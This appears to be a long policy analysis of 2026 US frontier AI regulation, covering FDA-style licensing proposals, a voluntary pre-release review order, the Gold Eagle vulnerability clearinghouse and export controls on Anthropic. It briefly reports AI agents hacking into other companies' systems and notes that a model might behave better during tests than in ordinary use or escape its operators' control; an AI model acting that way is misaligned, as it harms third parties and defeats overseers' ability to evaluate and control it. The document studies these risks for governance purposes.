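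The companies' warnings were also more than poor marketing. Since Krishnan's interview, both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). A company that had kept quiet about such risks could lose even more trust if it then had to admit such an incident.

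Some people in Washington offered the opposite explanation, that the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation had fed the backlash, according to PYMNTS, which cites the Financial Times. This fits the widespread view that the government has done too little, but Annenberg's figures also count against it as an explanation for the opposition to data centers, because that view hardly changed while local opposition grew.

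Krishnan treated the local complaints as more than a communication problem. He told Quinn on *Law, disrupted* that protecting communities was one of four aims of the national AI law the administration wanted, and spoke of their "rights about data centers that are close to them". He didn't say what those rights would be.

### Equity stakes for the public

Krishnan also suggested that AI companies give the public equity stakes, so ordinary people would receive part of the gain if AI made the companies rich. He did not mention the idea to Quinn later that month.

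Public ownership was already dividing Trump's circle. In early June, Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill under which the government would own 50% of AI companies, and Trump hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned of nationalization. Sacks admitted that the proposal appealed to people, including some conservatives.

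The objection applies strongly to Sanders's bill. A government that owned half of a company's voting shares could block most of what the other owners wanted. It would also profit from the products it was supposed to keep safe, so it could be tempted to let the company release a risky model early. Someone who opposed an FDA for AI because it would give officials too much power would be unlikely to prefer this bill.

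Shares that companies gave away voluntarily would be different, especially if they went to individual citizens and carried no votes. The public would then get income without giving the government control. Whether "nationalization" is a fair word depends on the size of the stake and the voting rights.

Either version would be a poor answer to the data center opposition, though, because a national shareholding spreads its benefits over the whole country while the noise and new power lines are local. A family in King George would get the same dividend as a family a thousand miles from any data center.

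### Trump's offer and the 2026 elections

Trump at first dismissed the opponents. He said communities that turned data centers away "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). He also called the opposition a "China PR thing". Experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that this was an exaggeration.

On September 29, after a White House meeting at which companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord, a reporter asked Trump whether his support for data centers could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. Trump replied that the companies would make communities "happy" and make "massive contributions" to them. The Straits Times did not report an amount or any rule that would hold companies to the promise. By late March, South Dakota's governor had already signed two bills with new requirements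 for large data centers to cover infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch. Such laws directly address the complaint about utility bills, which a donation to a school or a park would not.

Candidates in both parties made data centers an issue. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico called for an end to the state's sales-tax exemption for them, and Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, urged Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet. Both won in November. Texas also elected its first Democratic agriculture commissioner in 40 years, who had promised to support communities fighting data centers. In September, however, Data Center Watch had found only "limited evidence" that the issue consistently decides elections. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI more broadly. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted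 Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

The local votes were much clearer. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to Williams's *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (2026). Local measures that day included outright bans, limits on a site's electricity use, referendums on rezoning and rules requiring a public vote before a project could go ahead, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) found that voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control.

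These places were not a random sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already upset enough to collect signatures or press officials for a vote. Still, 40 losses out of 41 are hard to explain by selection alone, and the results match Annenberg's finding that majorities in both parties oppose local data centers.

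## What an FDA-style regulator for AI would do

No federal agency has a general power to reject an AI model, although county boards can reject a data center. The FDA can reject a drug, but that final decision is only a small part of how it regulates drugs. How well Krishnan's comparison works depends largely on the rest of the process.

### How a new drug reaches the market

A drug company first tests a new molecule on animals. Before testing it on people, the company must register it with the FDA as an "investigational new drug", so the agency knows about the product years before anyone can buy it. Human trials come in three phases. Phase I checks for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and works in patients. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the FDA sees the trials and their results at roughly the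 same time as the company.

The company then submits a new drug application, a huge file of trial results and manufacturing data. FDA reviewers weigh the benefits against the risks and approve or refuse the drug. The agency aims to decide on a standard application in about ten months and on a priority one in about six. But Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the whole regulatory process typically takes seven to eight years, so most of the time goes to the trials, as does most of the money. Estimates of the cost of bringing one drug to market, counting the failures, run from about $1 billion to more than $2 billion, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the main regulatory expense is the required experiments, not the agency's decision. The burden of an AI license would depend at least as much on the tests it required as on the months of waiting that Krishnan complained about.

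After approval, the FDA can order more trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, change a drug's warnings or take it off the market. Companies are less diligent once they have the approval they wanted. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they were supposed to do.

The FDA did not start out with a veto over most drugs. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could only inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones. Congress began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962.

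### The same steps for an invented model

Suppose a fictional company, Northfield, has built a frontier model called Heron, and the law treats Heron like a new drug.

Northfield would register Heron with the regulator before anyone outside the company used it. Testing could then go in stages, like drug trials. First, engineers would run Heron on computers with no internet connection and test whether it could break into networks, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. Next, outside experts would try to get around its safeguards, for instance by passing off an attack as routine security work. Finally, a few hundred vetted customers would use Heron while Northfield logged the results. The regulator could probably skip testing for effectiveness, which takes up much of a drug trial, because customers can see whether Heron writes good software.

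Northfield's application would contain the test results, a description of the safeguards and the proposed terms of release. Northfield would also have to explain how it protects Heron's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, since anyone who steals them can run a copy. The regulator's own engineers would repeat some of the tests. If they found that Heron could take over a company's network without human help, they might refuse the application or approve Heron only for vetted security firms. Northfield would face penalties if it released Heron anyway.

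After the release, Northfield would report serious incidents, and the regulator could order it to withdraw Heron. That would work if Heron ran only on Northfield's servers. If the company had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies on thousands of private computers, so the regulator would need to make the right decision before release.

Review speed would matter more for AI than it does for drugs. A ten-month review, like the FDA's standard one, would use up more than half of the 18 months that Krishnan called critical. A two-week review would avoid that delay but leave the regulator little time to repeat the tests.

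### Where the comparison breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's method "approval regulation". The regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go further. This veto power leads companies to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than they do. It also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with an agency that will judge their next product. Biden's 2023 order required testing but included no veto.

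Approval regulation needs a clearly defined product. A drug is a particular molecule, so doctors can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took the same thing. But if a customer trains Heron further on its own data, or connects it to software that lets it act on its own, Heron's abilities and risks may change. The law would have to define how much change makes a new product. If every change did, the regulator would have more applications than it could review, but if none did, a company could get a version without dangerous abilities approved and add them later.

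The law would also have to define which models need approval. Many proposals go by the amount of computation used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think this is a poor measure. Their main example is OpenAI's o1 model from September 2024, which got better answers by using more computing power on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Training computation is also hard to count because, for example, engineers restart failed runs and use one model to write training material for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover companies that spend a lot on AI research, whatever models they make.

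Carpenter and Ezell see a deeper problem in the limits of what tests can reveal. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and they can estimate how often it happens. With AI, people may be able to name a harm but not estimate its probability, and there may be harms nobody has thought of. Experts who attack a model to find its weaknesses mostly try scenarios they have already thought of. Regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when financial stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

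The third difficulty is that the risks can spread. A drug that fails its trials goes unused, and hardly anyone would steal it, but a rejected AI model would still be valuable to a thief, and a company abroad could build something similar. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run as well as before a release. That would give the regulator power over research inside a company, which goes much further than the process Krishnan describes, in which lawyers wait to launch a product.

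Still, Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems rule out approval regulation forever. Frontier models need so much computing power that data center operators could notice an unreported training run. The high cost also limits the number of companies a regulator would have to watch. Governments could begin with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learn from them what to test, though Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst accident could come first. Countries also don't always compete by weakening their rules. European drug regulators long asked for less evidence than the FDA but later moved toward its standards.

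They were writing in 2024, and testing for hacking has improved since then. Britain's AI Security Institute counted how many steps of a simulated network attack Mythos completed. A regulator could set a limit on that number, though it measures a model's ability and not the chance that someone will misuse it. An approval system would probably work best for hacking ability in models that stay on their makers' servers. It would work much worse for open-weight models, which anyone can modify, or for the danger that a model escapes human control.

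### Five tests of a licensing regime

Officials and critics often disagree about whether a given policy is a license. Five questions help to settle it:

1. **Application:** Must the developer apply for permission before release?
2. **Published standard:** Can the developer read in advance what a model has to satisfy?
3. **Refusal:** Can the government say no?
4. **Penalty:** Does the government punish release without permission?
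5. **Appeal:** Can the developer challenge a refusal before a court or another independent body?

The defining features of a license are an application, the possibility of refusal and a penalty. A published standard and a right of appeal make licensing fairer and more predictable, but it can exist without them.

Giving the government early access to models does not by itself meet any of the five tests. Tech Policy Press made a similar point in May about plans to give new models to the National Security Agency for classified evaluation. It argued that completing this evaluation would not mean a model had passed a safety review, and that the public would not know what the agency had learned.

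### Hassett's comparison and Amodei's plan

In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, urged Congress to create "an FDA-like regulatory regime" for large-scale uses of AI. The idea got much more attention on May 6, 2026, when Kevin Hassett compared future AI review to drug approval on Fox Business. He wanted to give companies "a clear road map", as quoted in Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). He was talking only about models that could "create vulnerabilities". Requiring such models to be "proven safe" before release would put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does.

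Hassett did not specify a standard of proof, a deadline or a penalty. The Daily Signal suggested that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could review models, but the center would have needed a new legal power to refuse one. Hassett's remark meets the application and refusal tests if taken literally, but he did not address the other three.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a fuller plan in June. He had previously favored transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and test results, because he thought it was too early to know which rules would help, but Mythos changed his mind. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes modeling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. Outside experts would test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss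 of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if a model failed.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework at the same time. It covers companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ mathematical operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending threshold would include a well-funded company with few customers. The revenue and spending thresholds follow the same logic as Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, but the framework would not cover a company that built a dangerous model with less computation, however rich it was. Anthropic concedes that the computation needed may fall, and suggests that the law might later use a threshold based on what models can do.

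Covered developers would have to test for the four dangers, publish the results and report serious incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator with access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports. The evaluator would publish a review, including any disagreement with the company. Anthropic recognizes that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator and suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

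Anthropic's framework is much looser than Amodei's comparison with aviation implies. It does not require a developer to apply for anything. A government agency would step in after one of four violations: missing reports, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a finding that a model as deployed poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. The table compares this with drug approval.

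| Test | New drugs | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Yes | No; developers test and publish |
| Published standard | Yes | Partly; it lists violations but does not define "significant risk" |
| Refusal | Yes | Only after a violation |
| Penalty | Yes, for selling without approval | Yes, but for breaking the rules, not for lacking permission |
| Appeal | Yes | Yes, through fast court review |

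Some of the optional safeguards would weaken the agency further. One would let it act only by suing, and another would bar it from relying on its own assessment of a model's danger. If the agency's engineers thought Heron was dangerous but Northfield and its evaluator disagreed, the agency could do nothing as long as the paperwork was in order. The FDA exists to make its own judgment. The June framework is closer to supervised self-testing than to an FDA for AI.

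On November 30, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), listing five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves without human involvement, and control over the industry's pace of progress. He now wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as public releases, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). This addresses Carpenter and Ezell's worry about dangerous models that nobody has released. Amodei also wanted a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

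### Delay, favoritism and the replies

Ross Marchand, who runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, argued in the Washington Examiner that approval agencies become too cautious. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025, about as many as a decade earlier, even though the number of drugs in testing had risen from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000. These figures are weak evidence of excessive caution, because many drugs fail in trials and those now in early testing are years from a decision. The better argument is that an AI regulator, like the FDA, would have an incentive to withhold approval, because the public blames regulators for approving harmful products but rarely notices when a good one arrives late.

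Marchand feared that an AI agency would reject models that give medical or other professional advice. Anthropic's plan would not let an agency reject models for that reason, because its power would cover only the four dangers. But the plan expects the list of dangers to change over time, so the agency's power could expand.

Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices notorious for long lines. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries do well despite safety regulation. Aviation is a fair example, but aircraft designs, like nuclear reactors, last long enough that a slow approval matters less than it would for an AI model. Krishnan's most frequent argument against a regulator was competition with China. Amodei's answer is to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies and protect American models from theft. That could preserve some of the American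 lead while American models went through testing, but it would do nothing about capable Chinese open-weight models that are already available.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects more to the power than to the delay. Londoño (2026) warned in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that an agency with a veto could punish companies the president disliked. The industry could also come to control the agency, a problem known as regulatory capture. Londoño thought the risk of retaliation was especially high for AI because people use it to write and create. A president who can hold back a model can pressure its maker over what the model tells people about politics.

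Anthropic's plan addresses this by requiring the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and letting companies challenge their treatment in court. These rules help only if judges act quickly, since a company that wins after a year may have lost most of the value of its model. But companies can also face retaliation without a licensing system. Londoño argued that the administration's informal methods, including the export controls it had just used against Anthropic, were in some ways worse than an FDA-style process, which would at least require public reasons and allow appeals. Because Londoño opposes licensing, this concession is strong support for a published standard and a right to appeal.

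The concern that companies would capture the regulator is harder to answer. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argued that the leading companies gain from a close partnership with the White House, and that making the process mandatory would only lock in their advantage. Anthropic's money thresholds would spare small companies the cost of compliance but would not stop a handful of large ones from shaping the tests. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms, but having few firms also makes a regulator easier to capture.

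### Why an executive order would not be enough

A president needs authority from a law or the Constitution to give orders to private companies. No existing law clearly lets the government require approval for AI models. Two days after Hassett's remark, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed this gap on the podcast episode *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*. Frazier and Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had proposed a voluntary system that used the Commerce Department's center.

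Trump gave up little by disclaiming any mandatory license in his June order, because the order could not lawfully have created one. Just Security pointed out that the order cited no statute for such a power, and predicted that the courts would have blocked a permit system without statutory authority.

Officials could try to stretch older laws to cover AI. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to demand test results from developers. Export controls are another option. The government can also label a company a supply-chain risk, which makes it harder to do business with federal agencies and their contractors. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) adds that emergency powers might allow restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency. Congress wrote none of these laws to judge whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Officials might use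 one to stop a particular model, but it would not give them a standard for approving other models.

A broad reading of an old law would also run into the "major questions" doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. A permit system for the frontier AI industry would almost certainly qualify. Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation needs a new law. A president who doesn't want an FDA for AI can therefore prevent one for a long time by opposing legislation, unless Congress has the votes to override a veto.

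### The First Amendment question

Even a law from Congress might face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a government order that stops speech before it happens. A developer could argue that a model is expression and that requiring a license for it is therefore a prior restraint.

The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish a program called Snuffle, but the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required an export license. A federal district court agreed with him that software could be speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals judges distinguished the code that people write and read from the version that only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

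Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text that people create with it, but not the weights. Even if a court disagreed about the weights, they expect it would still allow a licensing system with proper procedures. They are much less confident that a court would uphold laws that classify AI research as secret, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Both authors work at organizations concerned with AI's dangers, and they favor approval regulation as policy. Their conclusion about licensing is plausible, but no court has tested it on an AI model.

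They see administrative procedure as the bigger obstacle. An agency usually has to propose a rule, take public comments and defend the result in court, and AI developers may change their methods in the meantime. Congress could allow faster rulemaking for AI, but companies would have less chance to object before a rule took effect.

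## The voluntary review of new models before release

Trump's June order avoids most of these legal problems because it asks AI companies to cooperate without requiring anything of them. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the procedure for the "heads up" Krishnan described.

### How section 3 works

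Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the procedure. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge. The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

An invented company, Northfield, and its model, Heron, illustrate how the steps fit together. The government first measures Heron's "advanced cyber capabilities" with classified tests. These tests cover only hacking, though Krishnan also mentioned biology as a concern. A model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside section 3.

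If Heron scores above a classified threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and other officials. Read strictly, the text may let the director choose only the threshold, but the law firm Ropes & Gray describes the NSA as a gatekeeper for developers. The firm adds that a company may not know in advance whether its model counts, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Northfield can ask the government about Heron during its development, and officials may share test results with developers "as appropriate".

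Northfield can then give the government access to Heron for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Northfield and the government choose these partners together. These organizations may use Heron before the public can, so that they can fix weaknesses in the software that banks, power grids and other critical services depend on.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. Many news reports got this wrong. Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) described vetting "for up to a month before their public release", and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* made the same mistake. Suppose Northfield gives Heron to the government on September 1 and to its partners on October 1. The public might get it a week later or the following spring, because the order doesn't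 limit how long the partners can have it to themselves. The total wait could also be shorter than 30 days, since 30 days is a maximum and Northfield can offer the government two days or none.

### What the licensing clause does and doesn't forbid

Under section 3(c), nothing in "this section" authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, wrote that the text "explicitly forbids" an FDA for AI. That overstates the clause, which stops officials from claiming that section 3 gave them the power to license models. It does not take away their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic.

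The clause also doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law. It doesn't mention a regulatory body, though Krishnan remembered the order as ruling one out.

The order also gives companies little protection against pressure to take part. Section 5 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so Northfield could not sue under the order if officials hinted that staying out of the review would have consequences. Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary programs tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined, and that companies that stay out may then damage their reputations.

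PBS reported that on the day of the signing the White House posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and said such oversight would be overreach that chilled free speech and innovation. The word "all" leaves room for oversight of some models, which section 3 sets up.

### From the May draft to the signed order

The draft that Trump refused to sign on May 21 was almost the same document. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The draft already contained the licensing clause, word for word, so Trump did not add it to win over the draft's opponents. David Sacks had told Trump the night before that any federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary review might one day become compulsory. Gizmodo also cites a different explanation from Politico, that the top AI chief executives couldn't come to the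 ceremony and planned to send deputies.

Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders wrote to Trump, urging him to sign the order and calling for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models. Inside the White House, Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the proposal, according to WIRED. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that the White House could not put off an order forever because models would only get more powerful. Wiles and Bessent attended a meeting on June 1, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the order that night because he thought enough of the industry would accept a 30-day review.

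The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes from the draft:

- **Length of access:** The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before trusted partners got it. The signed order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14.
- **Commerce's role:** The draft told officials to consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department. The signed order adds the Commerce Secretary, who works through that director.

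Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a "minor win" for the industry but thought Sacks had lost overall, because Trump signed nearly the same text. The cut mattered more than that suggests, because ninety days would have been a sixth of the 18 months that Krishnan called critical, and would have covered only the government's time with the model. The second change gave Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, a recognized role shortly before he signed the export-control letter to Anthropic, although the change itself seems to be a formality.

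The order still gives the central decision to the NSA rather than to Commerce, which already had a center for testing models. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking. Ropes & Gray pointed out that companies outside the United States may face objections from their own governments if they hand an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

### Gold Eagle

Early access to a powerful model helps defenders only if somebody fixes the flaws it finds. Section 2 of the order required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for these flaws with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the order's deadline for forming it.

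Suppose a bank scans its systems with an AI model and finds a flaw in free software that thousands of other companies also use. The bank can report the flaw to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse through a platform that officials built with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The clearinghouse checks that the flaw is real and that nobody else is already working on it. Government and industry engineers then decide how urgent the flaw is and help fix it.

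In mid-July officials were still building a way to share this information without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. This is hard because a list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker. Officials also planned to use Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws, a month after the government forced the company to take it offline.

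CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes the 2021 discovery of a security flaw in Log4J, a logging tool used in much commercial software. Few companies keep a record of the open-source code in their products, so the government and industry took months to find and repair the affected systems. AI models could lead to many such cases at once.

Gold Eagle depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official told The Record that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend it to December 11. The House had not yet agreed by September 1, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy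 filed in a lawsuit over AI records.

The White House announcement does not give Gold Eagle a say in who may use a new model, but a news report three days later suggested that it would have one.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

On July 17, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models early, citing two people familiar with the matter. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reprints the story. Until then, the AI companies had chosen who got early access. Anthropic picked the partners for Project Glasswing, through which it shared Mythos, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. One person told CNBC that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies for access. One person also told CNBC that the government would have to explicitly approve the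 partners in future releases.

A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". This conflicts with the report, because the "scope" of a release would normally include who gets the model. Control over timing alone would be compatible with the report, since a company could choose its release date and still need approval for its early customers.

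Government records support CNBC's sources. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes an index that the government had to prepare for Protect Democracy's lawsuit. The index lists 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that name the trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The government explained that the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office. Apparently a company submits a list of customers, and officials reply with the names they have cleared.

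That gives officials more control than the order's phrase "collaborate with the Federal Government" suggests. But the index doesn't show whether officials ever removed a name, and if they cleared every customer, their influence would be small. The records also suggest that the national cyber director's office, not Gold Eagle, handled the lists. The first message went out five weeks before the voluntary framework was ready, at about the time OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

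The choice of partners can affect competition. Ropes & Gray warned of a tiered system in which some companies get the best models first. A bank that had Heron a month before its rivals could repair its systems sooner, and perhaps also use the model for ordinary work. Officials who clear some customers and not others could be picking winners and losers, which Krishnan did not want the government to do.

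Small organizations may do worst. The order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But if the partners come from AI companies' customer lists, they probably won't include a water plant in Indiana like the one Vance worried about.

### What is known of the secret framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but it would not describe the contents. The order classifies the tests of hacking ability but not the framework. An official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

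The next day, officials went over the final version at the White House with those three companies, as well as Meta, Nvidia and a few others, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) reported. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to Nolan or to Axios for its August *Scoop* (2026). The table compares their accounts with the order.

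| Subject | June order | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | 30-day review, preferably of a nearly finished model |
| Reviewers | NSA director decides what is covered | Officials from several offices |
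| Security | Protection against leaks and insiders | Secure storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Company and government choose together | Unclear who qualifies |
| Public reports of incidents | Not mentioned | No process |

The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. One person told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". The NSA's threshold may be more exact, but a company that can't see it has to guess. A cautious company might submit every new model, and the review could then cover many more than the few dangerous ones Krishnan had in mind.

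Nolan takes the limits on employees' access to mean that a company's staff could not freely use a model during the review. If so, the framework would interrupt the company's research, since AI companies use their unreleased models themselves. It would also address the danger from unreleased models, which checks on public releases miss. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved a model OpenAI had not released. But the government asked for models close to launch, so staff could have been using a model for months before the limits began.

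The exclusion of open-weight models is a bigger gap, because a check before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterward. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary program was unlikely to reach them anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

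American open-weight developers avoid the delay, but some told Nolan that they could lose customers to closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry at the August 4 meeting they were considering whether to add open-weight models to the review.

### Efforts to have the framework published

In September more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually favors regulation, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that usually opposes it, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

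Protect Democracy had already asked four government offices on August 7 for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, and it sued on September 1. Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the public should not simply trust an administration that had retaliated against an AI company before. The government soon handed over 132 pages. Gary Marcus, the professor who had called for an FDA-like regime in 2023, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy and the government then agreed on a narrower request.

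On October 13 the legal publication Lawfare set out what was still unknown. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, raised three questions:

- Which models does the framework cover?
- Who has access to the framework?
- Does it stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments?

The leaks contain partial answers to the first two questions. The third matters for safety testing because Britain's AI Security Institute provides one of the few outside checks on American models. Nolan reported that it tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models as recently as July. If the framework barred companies from sharing models with the institute, the public could lose test results like those it published for Mythos.

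The government refused the narrower request on October 30. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November. According to Bot Mutiny, the offices found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31.

The government argued mainly that disclosure could gravely damage national security. The exemption it used applies only to properly classified information, yet in August an official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it afterwards. It also claimed protection for trade secrets and other confidential business information in the messages about trusted partners, and for internal deliberations and legal advice.

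There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published threshold could help a company train a model to score just below it, and customer lists are commercially sensitive. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how a company applies, how long the review takes or who conducts it. A smaller AI company would need those facts to take part.

Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework and Gold Eagle. The government pointed to one document, a draft executive order dated May 24, three days after Trump called off the signing. The draft includes a discussion of legal authority between the national cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and the government withheld it too. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may keep these records secret.

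## Export controls and the charge of unofficial licensing

In June, before officials finished the voluntary framework in August, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved customers. The order to Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that companies don't release a model without permission even though no law requires it.

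### How export law can reach an AI model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which civilian technologies with military uses need an export license. It normally does this through published rules and lists, but it can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. Commerce has used these letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

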